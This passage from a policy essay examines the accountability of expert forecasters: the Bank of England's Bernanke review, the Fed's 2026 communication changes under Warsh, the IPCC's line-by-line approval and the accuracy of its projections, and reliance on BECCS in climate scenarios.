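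The most serious problems Bernanke found were in the Bank's software and models. Some key software was out of date, COMPASS had significant shortcomings, and years of makeshift fixes had left a system so unwieldy that staff struggled to run alternative scenarios or learn from past errors. Staff also tended to make small adjustments to the previous forecast, using their own judgement to compensate for weaknesses in the models. This could make them slower to notice that the economy had changed.

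Bernanke made 12 recommendations. The main ones were to:

- modernise the software and replace or thoroughly rebuild COMPASS
- have staff regularly report large forecast errors, and their causes, to the MPC
- publish selected scenarios, for example of what would happen if one of the MPC's main assumptions proved wrong
- put less emphasis on the central forecast, especially where the MPC disagrees with the path of rates it assumes
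- stop publishing fan charts.

The Bank of England promised to act on all 12 recommendations in Ben Bernanke's 2024 review of its forecasting. It agreed that fan charts had not worked well for telling the public about risks, but was less sure that scenarios could fully replace them.

Some critics thought Bernanke had been too cautious because he deferred the question of whether the MPC should publish its own expected path for interest rates. The review also did little to address the monetarist argument that rapid growth of the money supply in 2020 foreshadowed the inflation. Bernanke's checklist for new models covers energy, housing and wages but not money growth.

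Scenarios also make the Bank harder to hold accountable, because outsiders cannot score them as they can a fan chart, which states probabilities. If the Bank publishes one scenario in which inflation fades and another in which it persists, almost any outcome will resemble one of them. Scenarios may well help the MPC to think and the public to understand its choices, but they are a poor substitute for a forecast that can turn out wrong. The Bank would make up for some of this loss if it regularly published reports on its past errors.

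The Bank has since made some of these changes. In May 2025 it published two scenarios alongside its central projection, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation. Since November 2025 the minutes have included a short statement from each MPC member explaining their view. Readers can now compare what each member expected with what happened, which they can't do with anonymous dots.

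### The Federal Reserve's turn in 2026

Kevin Warsh, a long-standing critic of forward guidance, became chair of the Federal Reserve in 2026. At his first meeting, in June, he declined to submit a projection, so the dot plot of policymakers' rate projections had 18 dots instead of 19 (Saphir, 2026, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*). The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, also dropped wording from its statement that had suggested the next move would be a cut. A majority of policymakers saw advantages in a shorter statement, according to the June *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The new statement ended by promising that the committee "will deliver price stability", without indicating what that would require.

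*Warsh Sets Up Five Task Forces To Make Changes to Federal Reserve* (Cortright, 2026) reports that Warsh did not commit to continuing press conferences after meetings either. These changes could reverse a long trend. Paulson recalls that the FOMC did not even announce its decisions until 1994, and it has told the public steadily more since then.

Warsh also appointed five task forces, including one on communications. In July, the Federal Reserve (2026) named the communications group's leaders: Peter Fisher, a professor of practice at the University of Washington; Arminio Fraga, a former head of Brazil's central bank; and Mervyn King, Carney's predecessor at the Bank of England. They work independently but present their findings to the FOMC, not to Congress. Fisher and King had already criticised central banks for sounding too precise or too knowledgeable, according to LPL Research's *What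 We Know About the Fed's Task Forces* (2026). They may be right, but when a chair picks reviewers whose views are close to his own, their agreement is a weaker test of those views.

Warsh's colleagues have been more guarded. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed's Waller says forward guidance 'more art than science'* that Governor Christopher Waller accepted that the committee could communicate less but warned against discarding too much.

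The committee raised its rate to a range of 3.75% to 4% in September, as investors had expected. Warsh had stopped submitting a dot (his individual rate projection), but investors still found guidance in his speeches. At Jackson Hole in August, he said that "we have work to do" on inflation. Clark Center's *Clearer communications* (2026) describes how investors took this to mean that rates would rise. In the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September, the official in charge of market operations attributed the shift in investors' expectations partly to policymakers' statements and partly to inflation data.

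The review was still unfinished in late November. Warsh had said in June that a new framework might be in place by the end of the year, but on 19 November Paulson was still looking forward to the task force's ideas. The committee published projections in September, and an investment manager quoted in EconoTimes' *Impax* (2026) on 2 December expected another dot plot with the 9 December decision. *The Fed came close to an October rate hike, FOMC minutes show* (Rogers, 2026) reported that the committee held rates at 3.75% to 4% in October, a decision described in the minutes as "a close call". *Market Minute* (2026), from the consultancy RSM, forecast a quarter-point rise.

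### Whether published forecasts trap the committee

Warsh's main objection to the dot plot is that policymakers feel pressure to stick to their projections even after conditions change, according to American Banker's *Federal Open Market Committee meeting*. A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose the best interest rate turns out to be *r\**, but the committee has announced *rᵃ*. It wants to set the best rate but also dislikes breaking its word, so it chooses the rate *r* that minimises

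(*r* − *r\**)² + *k*(*r* − *rᵃ*)²

where *k* measures how much it minds breaking its word. The solution is

*r* = (*r\** + *krᵃ*)/(1 + *k*)

If the best rate is 5%, the announced rate is 4% and *k* is one third, the committee sets 4.75%, a quarter of a percentage point too low. If *k* is zero, the committee sets 5%, and the announcement does no harm.

Evidence from 2022 suggests that the trap is real but limited. In December 2021 the median dot for the Fed's rate at the end of 2022 was 0.9%. The rate ended that year at 4.25% to 4.5%, so the committee was willing to abandon its projections. But it did not start raising rates until March 2022, when inflation was already far above target, and critics blame the delay on its earlier promise to keep rates near zero until the labour market had recovered. Warsh joked in June that his colleagues had filled in their projections using pencils with big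 erasers, and said they did not feel bound by the projections. If so, *k* is small, and the dots are less of a trap than Warsh suggests.

Warsh also argues that investors pay too much attention to the Fed and too little to the economy. Milo (2026), in *Fed Communication and Market Attention*, tested this with more than 300,000 reports by professional forecasters. When the Fed communicated more, forecasters predicted its interest rate more accurately but became worse at predicting the economy and longer-term bond yields. Their economic forecasts also moved closer to the Fed's. In theory, clearer communication could instead have freed them to study the economy, because they would need less time to work out what the Fed will do.

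This is the best evidence for Warsh's position, but it does not settle what to do about the dot plot, because investors who lose the dots may just study the chair's speeches more closely, as they did in August. Milo's result also matters for accountability. If outside forecasters copy the central bank, comparing its accuracy with theirs, as Bernanke did in Britain, is a weaker test than it seems.

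The case for keeping the dots is that they show how many policymakers hold each view. In June, nine policymakers thought rates would have to rise in 2026, eight thought they could stay where they were and one wanted a cut. Six of the nine expected more than one quarter-point rise. The minutes published three weeks later reported only that "many" policymakers saw rates within or slightly below the current range at the end of the year and "many other" saw them above it. Without the dots, the public could not have known that the committee was evenly divided.

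This was useful information, because President Trump had chosen Warsh expecting him to cut rates. Brooks (2026) writes in *How Will Markets Trade the Fed?* that, according to Trump, Warsh phoned the president the week before the December meeting to say the economy was in great shape. Such a call is not improper in itself, but the public can more easily tell whether policymakers gave in to political pressure when it can compare their decision with their earlier projections.

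Without forecasts, it is also harder to show that a policymaker was wrong. In August Warsh said the committee must be confident that inflation was moving to target "clearly and at sufficient speed", as he recalled in September (Warsh, 2026, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*). This standard includes no number, so outsiders cannot tell when the committee has met it. The 2013 threshold did include a number, so the public could see within eight months that it had failed.

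The Fed could keep most of this scrutiny without implying a promise. It could publish how it would respond if, for example, inflation stayed above 3% or unemployment rose to 5%, instead of predicting a single path for rates. Beth Hammack, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, argues that explaining the committee's responses in this way is a form of accountability distinct from forward guidance, according to Central Banking's *Hammack* (2026). Attaching names to the projections would also help, since nobody can hold anonymous forecasters to account.

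### Who holds central bankers to account

| | Bank of England | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation target | The Chancellor sets it | The Fed sets it, within goals from Congress |
| Hearings | The Treasury Committee questions MPC members regularly | The chair testifies to both houses of Congress twice a year |
| Minutes | Published with the decision | Published three weeks later, with transcripts after about five years |
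| Missed target | The governor writes an open letter to the Chancellor | No letter required |
| Outside review | The Bank's board commissioned Bernanke | The chair appointed the task forces |
| Dismissal | For reasons such as long absence, bankruptcy or unfitness | Governors only "for cause" |

Central banks do well on two of Bovens's three parts of accountability, information and debate. In Britain, for example, if inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor explaining why this happened, what the MPC is doing about it and how long inflation will take to return to target. Because the requirement is automatic, ministers don't have to ask for an explanation and risk seeming to interfere.

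Central bankers face few consequences for bad forecasts. The Bank of England's governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor when inflation strays too far from its target, but the letter carries no penalty, and Andrew Bailey, the governor when inflation passed 11%, kept his job. Rules against dismissal protect officials who forecast badly as well as those who raise rates before an election. The main remaining sanction is to refuse reappointment, which is not equally available in every case. The Chancellor can deny outside members of the Monetary Policy Committee a second three-year term, but the governor serves a single eight-year term. A US president can replace the Federal Reserve's chair after four years for any reason, including resentment of high rates.

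The weakest point is who orders the outside reviews. The Bank of England and the Fed both chose their own reviewers, and US law bars Congress's auditors from examining monetary policy decisions. A House of Lords committee proposed in 2023 that Parliament review the Bank's remit and performance every five years. A fixed timetable would stop the Bank from choosing when to face scrutiny and politicians from ordering a review simply because rates had risen.

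### What depends on quick feedback

Open letters require an agreed monthly measure of inflation. Quick results also give reviewers far more evidence. The missile estimate's main forecast produced one result in 15 years, while a bank that publishes a one-year forecast every quarter can check 40 in a decade. Because those 40 forecasts overlap, they contain about as much information as ten independent ones.

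Even so, evidence builds up slowly. If a bank's 90% bands are well calibrated, inflation still has about a 7% chance of falling outside them at least three times in ten independent forecasts. A forum that saw three misses in a decade would have good reason to suspect the bank's methods but could not rule out bad luck.

Other safeguards do not depend on quick results. A body that forecasts slow or rare events could still publish its minutes and assumptions, attribute views to named members and give outside reviewers full access. But these safeguards are a stronger reason to give such a body protected staff than to give it the final decision, because the public might not discover for decades that its decisions were bad.

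Central banks are now making longer-term forecasts of their own. In June, some FOMC members argued that AI would eventually lower inflation by reducing production costs, although investment in AI was pushing up some prices at the time. One of Warsh's task forces is studying AI's economic effects, and all three of its leaders have ties to the AI industry. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen invests in AI companies, Asha Sharma is an executive at Microsoft, and the economist Charles Jones is on leave at the AI company Anthropic. If the FOMC kept rates low because it expected AI to raise productivity soon, and that didn't happen, inflation would probably rise. But it would be hard to tell how much of the rise was due to that mistake rather than to oil prices or tariffs.

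## The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

Climate scientists can wait decades to learn whether a projection was right, far longer than central bankers. The governments that use their projections also help word them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has assessed climate research for governments since 1988 and now has 195 members. It has no power over emissions, but negotiators use its reports in UN climate talks, and campaigners have used them as evidence in court.

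### How the panel writes a report

The panel has three working groups, which cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways to cut emissions. Their authors are unpaid volunteers who assess published studies. A full set of reports takes five to seven years:

1. Governments approve an outline with chapter titles and suggested topics. De Pryck (2022), in *Governmental Approval*, notes that some have used this stage to resist terms such as "fossil fuel".
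2. Governments nominate experts, and the panel's elected bureau selects the authors. For the sixth assessment, completed in 2023, it chose 721 people from 2,858 nominations.
3. The authors write drafts, which other experts and governments review. The sixth assessment drew on 66,000 papers and almost 200,000 review comments, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas* emissions.
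4. Governments approve each Summary for Policymakers line by line, in a meeting that usually lasts a week.

Approval requires consensus. Authors sit on a podium, answer objections and suggest new wording. If delegates cannot agree on a passage, the chair sends it to a smaller group. If a government still disagrees, it can record its objection in a footnote or the minutes, or the delegates can all agree to delete the passage.

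According to the IPCC, the authors' presence ensures that changes to the summary are consistent with the full report. Governments accept the full report as a whole, without editing it. But the panel may change it afterwards to match the summary, as long as it lists the changes in writing.

US intelligence estimates would be similar if the White House and both parties in Congress had to agree on every sentence. The panel therefore has little protection from political influence in the part of its work that most readers see.

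### Policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive

Resources' *Understanding the IPCC* describes a core principle of the panel, that reports should be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Authors may explain what a carbon tax would probably do but may not recommend one.

Governments sometimes use the IPCC's rule against prescribing policy to object to projections. A draft of the 2022 summary on cutting emissions stated that, unless governments strengthened their policies, emissions would rise and lead to median warming of 2.4 to 3.5°C by 2100. Saudi Arabia objected that this was prescriptive. The authors did not accept the objection. The sentence described what would happen under existing policies and did not recommend changing them.

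Like the Congressional Budget Office's ban on recommendations, the rule does not remove inductive risk.

### Confidence and likelihood

The panel has standard terms for probability, of which these are the main ones:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
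| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors also state their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. They often put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, which US intelligence analysts are not allowed to do. In 2013 they wrote that the average global temperature in 2016–2035 would "likely" be 0.3 to 0.7°C above that of 1986–2005, and added "medium confidence". It is hard for readers to know how much "medium confidence" should weaken "likely".

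The ranges also overlap, so anything "very likely" is "likely" too, which makes calibration harder to judge. If 95% of the findings that the panel called "likely" came true, a critic could suspect excessive caution but could not show that the panel had misused the word.

### How accurate the temperature projections have been

Most of the panel's temperature figures are projections. If one proves wrong, the cause may be a mistake about how the climate works or a wrong assumption about how much people would emit.

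Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections with the warming that followed their publication, up to 2017 at the latest. Fourteen came from 11 papers published between 1970 and 1993, and the other three were the main projections from the panel's first three assessments. A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Ten passed, four had projected too much warming, and three had projected too little.

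The researchers next asked how much warming each model produced for a given amount of forcing, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences trap. They calculated

*response* = 3.7 × Δ*T*/Δ*F*

where Δ*T* is the warming in degrees, Δ*F* is the change in human-caused forcing in watts per square metre, and 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Suppose a model assumed that forcing would rise by 1.5 and projected 0.9°C of warming, but forcing rose by only 1.0 and the world warmed by 0.6°C. The projection was 50% too high, yet the response is 2.2°C in both cases, so the model treated the climate correctly and only its assumption about forcing was wrong.

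On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections passed. The panel's three projections passed both tests. James Hansen's middle scenario from 1988 failed the first test because it assumed too much forcing, but it passed the second. Temperatures have since moved closer to that scenario, and a comparison that RealClimate updated in January 2026 shows them only slightly below it.

The adjustment is fair to climate modellers, who cannot be expected to foresee economic growth or new technology. But it is less helpful to a city planning sea defences, which needs to know how warm the world will get and so depends on the emissions scenarios too.

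The results also make some of the early models look better than they were. Several from the 1970s overestimated the warming from carbon dioxide because they ignored the heat that oceans absorb, but they also left out every other greenhouse gas. The two errors roughly cancelled out, so the projections matched observed temperatures. Three of the 17 projections came from Hansen's 1988 model, so not all of them were independent. Success in projecting the global average temperature also does not show that models can project local rainfall.

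### Whether the latest projections are too low

In Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, Hausfather extended the comparison to newer models and to temperatures up to 2025:

| Models used for | Against warming since 1970 | Against recent warming |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth assessment (2007) | About right | Too slow since the early 2000s |
| Fifth assessment (2013) | About 10% too fast | Too slow over the past 18 years |
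| Sixth assessment (2021) | About 23% too fast | About right |

In its sixth assessment, the panel thought that too many of the newest models overestimated warming, so it combined the models with other evidence to produce lower projections. That decision now looks less safe. *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates* (Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) re-estimates how much the world will have warmed by the time carbon dioxide doubles, if it rises by 1% a year. The paper's range is 1.9 to 2.6°C, compared with the panel's 1.2 to 2.4°C, and its central estimate of 2.25°C is a quarter above the panel's 1.8°C.

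They give two reasons. First, natural variation, such as cool phases in the Pacific, held down temperatures in the decades that earlier researchers used to test the models. Second, satellite measurements of the energy entering and leaving the Earth fit the faster-warming models better. Carbon Brief's *How a record-high ‘energy imbalance’ is driving global warming* also reports that the surplus of incoming energy has grown faster than models projected.

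*The world is on track to warm 25% more* (Aris, 2026) reports other scientists' reactions. Steven Sherwood called the conclusion plausible. Drew Shindell welcomed the correction for natural variation but was not yet convinced that the satellite trends were a good test of models. Hausfather thinks it is too early to tell. The world has warmed by about 0.4°C per decade over the past 15 years, but that period began with a cool La Niña and ended soon after a warm El Niño.

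The 2013 forecast is simpler to check because it gave a temperature range and a probability. Climate Lab Book's *Comparing climate predictions with subsequent observations* (2023) found that 2016–2022 fell in the middle to warmer half of the range. Forster (2026) puts the average for 2016–2025 at 1.26°C above 1850–1900. In 2013 the panel put 1986–2005 at 0.61°C above the same baseline, so 2016–2025 was about 0.65°C warmer than 1986–2005, or slightly less on revised data. If warming continues at 0.27°C per decade, the average for all 20 years of the forecast will be about 0.14°C higher than for the first ten, which would put it near the top of the range or above it.

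One miss would not discredit a forecast with a stated probability of at least 66%. But together with the newer research, it suggests that the panel's authors have recently been more likely to understate warming than to exaggerate it. The panel does not plan to complete its next assessment until 2029, so readers will have to wait longer for a correction than they would with a central bank, which can revise its forecast in three months.

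### The Himalayan glacier error

In its worst known mistake, the panel overstated how fast the Himalayan glaciers would melt. Its 2007 report on impacts said the likelihood of their disappearing by 2035 was very high if warming continued at its current rate. Many of those glaciers are far too thick to melt that fast. The authors had taken the date from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. Reviewers had queried the passage, but the authors did not correct it.

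The panel admitted the error in January 2010. Two months earlier, someone had published emails stolen from climate scientists at a British university. Critics read the emails as evidence that the scientists had tried to keep opposing views out of the literature. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* describes how the two events led the panel to change its procedures and set up a task force to restore its credibility.

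The UN and the panel also asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, for an independent review. In August 2010 the reviewers concluded that the assessment process had been successful overall but needed reform. They wanted:

- an executive committee that included people from outside the panel
- a single term for the chair
- a policy on conflicts of interest
- stricter checks that authors had answered reviewers' main comments
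- clear labelling of sources that had not gone through peer review.

The reviewers also criticised how authors expressed uncertainty. Some had claimed high confidence on little evidence, and others had claimed it for statements too vague to refute. The reviewers advised authors to give probabilities only when they had enough evidence.

After explaining itself to an outside forum, the panel adopted many of the reforms in 2011, including a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for correcting errors. But its chair, Rajendra Pachauri, rejected calls to resign and stayed until 2015.

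Line-by-line approval did not prevent the error, because the date appeared in a chapter, not the summary. Governments examine the summary closely, but the thousands of pages it summarizes depend on ordinary scientific review.

### What governments change

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared drafts with final versions of all eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments. Every summary grew by between 17% and 53% during government review and approval.

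The researchers also classified the purpose of 886 changes to the fifth assessment's summary on impacts. IPCC authors had made about two-thirds of them before the meeting, in response to written comments, mostly to improve clarity, rigour and explanation. Changes made in the meeting more often added examples or made the text more relevant to policy.

These figures count against the idea that governments mainly cut. But a longer summary isn't necessarily a stronger one, since adding caveats also lengthens it. The researchers were also judging why changes were made to a summary they knew well, and one of them, Chris Field, had co-chaired the group that wrote it. Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* quotes Field calling the approval process "a little jewel".

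Mach and colleagues found serious cuts where governments failed to agree. In 2014 governments removed three figures and ten figure panels showing emissions by region or income group from the summary on cutting emissions. This material could have affected what richer and poorer countries expected of each other in the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement. Governments also deleted a box on the UN climate convention's goal of avoiding dangerous climate change from that year's synthesis report, although they had approved a similar box in the summary on impacts.

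The section on international cooperation was affected most. Stavins (2014), in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?*, described how delegates would not take up the draft in the full meeting, so the working group's co-chairs sent it to a smaller group at about 11 p.m. and allowed two hours to agree on a text. Many of the delegates were climate negotiators, and they rejected anything that conflicted with their countries' positions. Almost 75% of the text was removed. Stavins, who had led the drafting, blamed the procedure rather than the delegates, because it required negotiators to approve an assessment of their own agreements.

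Governments can also influence the text through its authors. *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) examined 4,954 government comments on the draft of the 2022 summary on cutting emissions. The IPCC's authors acted on 31% of them, and were more likely to act on a comment when some of the passage's authors worked in the country that sent it. On one passage about energy demand, British academics made up 12% of the team, which raised a British comment's chance of being acted on by about nine percentage points.

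The comparison accounts for some countries sending better comments and some passages attracting more changes. It does not fully rule out the innocent explanation that governments' comments are likely to make sense to the national experts who write the reports because governments consult those same experts.

Crippa and Bayer suspect career incentives, since authors may want government appointments or research funding for their field. They doubt that governments apply direct pressure, because they found no clear effect among authors who worked outside universities and research institutes, including those in ministries. But when they showed 167 authors invented comments with randomly assigned nationalities, academics did not favour their own governments. The explanation is less well established than the correlation, because the experiment was too small to be conclusive and asked authors to decide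 alone, whereas in practice they decide in teams.

### Shared ownership or weaker findings

Supporters of line-by-line approval argue that it gives governments shared ownership of the science. Pachauri told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had "full ownership" of the report because they had approved it. A negotiator who has accepted a sentence in the summary cannot easily dispute it at the next climate conference.

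Critics reply that governments reach agreement by making the language vaguer. *Prolepsis and Rendering Futures in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Reports* retells the climate scientist Michael Mann's account of a 1995 dispute in which delegates from major oil-exporting countries objected to describing human influence on the climate as "appreciable". After two days the meeting settled on "discernible". The new word was weaker, but the oil exporters had now agreed that humans were affecting the climate, which was more useful politically than a stronger sentence they could reject.

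Authors can sometimes keep text that governments oppose. De Pryck recounts that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice in 2014 but kept it after the authors threatened to resign. *Changing climate change* describes how China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed text in 2013 that linked warming to the total carbon dioxide ever emitted. The authors had prepared for resistance, and the text stayed in. Mach and colleagues found that it grew by 90%.

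A government that approves a report's summary may still not support the report. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, then stated that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Later that year it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a proposal for the UN climate conference to "welcome" the report.

Government approval seems most useful for findings about the physical climate. Authors can support these findings with measurements, and a reluctant government's consent is good evidence that a finding is hard to deny. Approval works badly when the findings are about governments themselves, such as those on emissions by income group or the success of treaties. Stavins suggested directing readers to the technical summaries, which governments comment on but do not approve line by line. That would preserve the findings, but fewer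 governments would feel bound by them. Governments have still copied the approval model for other scientific panels, including the one on biodiversity.

### The US withdrawal

On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the panel, the UN climate treaty and 64 other international bodies. According to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026), the administration's reason was that these bodies "no longer serve American interests".

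The IPCC has no formal exit procedure. The day after the United States announced its withdrawal, the panel responded that participation was voluntary and open to every member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization, with or without an announcement. The United States had already stopped taking part. In 2025 it missed both of the panel's plenary meetings, the first it had ever missed, and it nominated no authors for the seventh assessment. NASA ended the contract for the unit that supported the working group on cutting emissions, and abolished the job of Kate Calvin, one of the group's two co-chairs.

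The loss of US funding may matter more than the announcement. The United States has given about $67 million over the panel's history, around 30% of all voluntary contributions, but gave nothing in 2025. Other countries made up the difference when Trump cut funding in 2017. This time contributions were already falling, and in October 2025 the panel asked its members to give more.

American scientists are still involved. Carbon Brief counted 55 authors nominated through other channels at US institutions across the three main reports. Universities and charities are raising money for their travel, which the government would normally pay for.

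The US government has no say over the wording of the reports while it stays away. It had sent 540 of the comments that Crippa and Bayer counted by country, more than any other government, and the reports' authors acted on 37% of them. Its absence removes a possible veto, but it also lets American officials dismiss the seventh assessment as something they never approved. The panel plans to publish the final synthesis report by late 2029, after the next US president takes office, so a new administration could still send a delegation to help approve it.

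## Climate scenarios and carbon removal technology

The panel bases its warming projections on scenarios of future emissions, which economic modelling teams outside the panel now write. In the assessment completed in 2014, most of the scenarios that kept warming low relied on removing carbon dioxide from the air with a technology that hardly existed. A year later, governments adopted a temperature goal that would be very hard to reach without carbon removal, which few of their citizens had heard of.

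### How the models find a path

The teams use integrated assessment models, computer programs that link a simplified climate to the economy and the energy system. A typical one works like this:

1. The modellers choose a temperature limit and convert it into a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that people can still emit. For a 66% chance of staying below 2°C, Fuss, Canadell and colleagues (2014), in *Betting on negative emissions*, put the budget at no more than 1,200 billion tonnes from 2015, or about 30 years of emissions at the rate of the time.
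2. They enter assumptions about economic growth, energy demand, and what each technology will cost in each decade.
3. They choose a discount rate, the percentage by which a cost counts for less with each year it is delayed.
4. The computer searches for the mix of technologies that meets the limit at the lowest total discounted cost.

The discount rate matters because carbon removal comes late in the century. At a discount rate *r*, a cost *C* that falls *t* years from now counts today as

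*C*/(1 + *r*)*ᵗ*

Suppose it costs £100 to avoid emitting a tonne today, or £300 to take a tonne out of the air in 50 years.

| Discount rate | Cutting a tonne now | Removing a tonne in 50 years, at today's value | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £100 | £182 | Cut now |
| 3% | £100 | £68 | Remove later |
| 5% | £100 | £26 | Remove later |

The answer switches at a rate of about 2.2%, although nothing about either technology has changed.

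Economists have a reasonable argument for discounting. If someone invests £100 at 5%, it grows to about £1,150 in 50 years, enough to remove nearly four tonnes. But this helps people in 50 years only if someone invests the money for them and they can buy the removal. Anderson and Peters (2016) point out that the models often assume perfect knowledge of future technologies, so in those models removal always works when it is needed.

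The assumption that removal will succeed can decide the result. If failure means that each tonne left in the air does £1,000 of damage, an even chance of failure makes the expected cost of waiting £650 in 50 years. At the 3% discount rate, that is £148 today, so cutting emissions now is cheaper. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below about 20%. A modeller who assumes success sets that chance at zero, which is the kind of judgement about acceptable error that Rudner described.

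### Bioenergy with carbon capture and storage

The models used bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) more than any other removal technology. Plants absorb carbon dioxide as they grow. An operator burns them to make electricity, or ferments them into fuel, then captures the carbon dioxide this releases and pumps it underground. If new plants replace the old ones, carbon moves from the air into rock, and the operator has energy to sell. How much carbon this removes in practice depends on what farmers grew on the land before and how much fuel people burn to harvest, process and transport the crop.

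Fuss and colleagues examined 116 scenarios from the 2014 IPCC assessment that were consistent with keeping warming below 2°C. In 101 of them, the world reached net negative emissions after 2050, meaning it removed more carbon dioxide than it emitted. Bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) appeared in 104, though some of these used it only to offset part of the remaining emissions. In the low-warming scenarios, BECCS removed between 2 and 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2050, equal to 5% to 25% of global emissions in 2010.

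Fuss and colleagues called the technology "untested". Two years later, Anderson and Peters counted one large demonstration plant in the world. They estimated that the crops in a typical scenario would cover one to two times the area of India.

The 116 scenarios were not independent, so the count of 101 is weaker evidence of expert agreement than it appears. Anderson and Peters worked with 76 low-warming scenarios that reported enough data, and all 76 came from five models. Running the same model many times shows how its results vary with the inputs, but provides little evidence about whether its assumptions are right.

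### How the lowest pathway was chosen

In *The politics of anticipation*, Beck and Mahony (2018) trace how bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) entered the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In 2006 the IPCC decided to stop writing its own scenarios and ask modelling teams for them, so that it would only assess knowledge, not produce it. Experts met in 2007 to choose a few standard pathways for climate scientists to use. They disagreed about whether the lowest should reach a forcing of 2.9 or 2.6 watts per square metre in 2100. Only one team had produced a 2.6 pathway. It required a massive expansion of BECCS, and the team itself doubted that this was feasible.

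Malte Meinshausen, Bill Hare and others argued that leaving out the 2.6 pathway would be policy-prescriptive, because politicians would never see that future assessed. A committee checked the pathway's logic and calculations, and four modelling groups produced their own versions, all of which relied on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). The committee recommended the pathway.

Meinshausen and Hare had a good argument, since excluding the pathway would also have steered policy, leaving the experts no neutral option. But the committee's tests could establish only that the calculations were correct and that other models gave similar answers, not that anyone would build the plants or accept the plantations. The panel's earlier scenarios had started from plausible social and economic trends, whereas the new ones started from a physical end point. Beck and Mahony argue that this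 change allowed for more speculative technologies, even though the panel had made it partly to keep its distance from politics.

### Hidden policy or harmless exploration

Beck and Mahony argue that the panel's pathways have "world-making" power. In their account, the 2.6 pathway showed a route to 2°C, which made that goal look achievable before the Paris Agreement of 2015 and turned BECCS into a serious policy option. EU officials also influenced the pathways, since they had been asking for a low one.

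Anderson and Peters are harsher, arguing that the promise of BECCS lets governments keep burning fossil fuels while appearing to honour the Paris Agreement. They call the technology "an unjust and high-stakes gamble" because poor communities that emitted little will suffer most if it fails. Modellers also tended to report only net emissions, unintentionally hiding how much removal their scenarios contained. Anderson and Peters would still fund research on removal, but they would have governments plan as though it will not work at scale.

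Modellers defend their scenarios as explorations of options, not recommendations. The documents that set up the pathways disclaimed any "judgment as to their desirability". Fuss and colleagues, who included Peters, wrote that their research agenda was "not a call for large-scale BECCS deployment". They added that some removal will probably be necessary because nobody knows how to eliminate all emissions from farming, industry and transport. The scenarios without removal technologies were also much more expensive, which politicians would want to know.

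Geoengineering Monitor's *Responses to* (2016), on a campaign group's site, describes a letter to Anderson and Peters that compared removal technologies to a life preserver thrown to a drowning person. The comparison is a good argument for developing these technologies, but it doesn't justify emitting more carbon in the expectation of removing it later.

The modellers are right about what they claimed, but a minister who wants to stay below 2°C and learns that 104 of 116 scenarios use BECCS will probably still conclude, despite the disclaimer, that the country needs it. Beck and Mahony accept that modellers try to explain the limits of their work, but say the warnings often get lost before the results reach users. They also quote Valérie Masson-Delmotte, a co-chair of the panel's next assessment, who conceded that the 2014 report had included negative emissions "not in a fully transparent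 way". For its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the panel planned to assess the feasibility of some of the technologies common in the models' scenarios.

### What governments did

The Paris Agreement commits countries to balance emissions and removals in the second half of the century. In 2019 Britain made net zero emissions by 2050 a legal target. The UK government later commissioned a review of removals, and its response, *Independent review on greenhouse gas removals* (2026), cites the panel and Britain's Climate Change Committee as recognising that removals will be important for reaching the target. The government has promised up to £21.7 billion over 25 years for carbon capture of all kinds and has spent over £80 million on removal research. It plans to top up the price companies get for removing carbon, and is designing a separate subsidy for BECCS power stations.

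The main candidate for that subsidy was Drax, a power station in Yorkshire that burns imported wood pellets. Its owner planned to spend £2 billion on carbon capture but paused the project until the government made a firm commitment, as Buli and Twidale reported in *Britain's Drax pauses $2.5 billion biomass carbon capture plans*. Ministers granted planning permission in January 2024, according to Keating in *'Negative emissions': Government gives planning green light to Drax BECCS project*. The government still did not subsidise capture, but in 2025 it signed a contract to support the station's ordinary wood-burning from 2027 to 2031. The Chemical Engineer's *Subsidies for Drax to halve as UK government sees 'more limited role'* quotes the government's view that carbon capture there would "take time to implement".

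Drax's *Full year results for the twelve months ended 31 December 2025* (2026) reports that the company wrote off £48 million on the project and kept it only as a long-term option. *Energy giant Drax pulls out of UK climate plan* (Earl, 2026) reports that ministers had ignored advice to tie the company to an agreement on carbon capture. In August the Environment Agency gave Drax a permit for capture equipment on two of its generating units, but *Drax receives carbon-capture permit as funding question remains* (Salvador, 2026) notes that operating the equipment still depends on government money.

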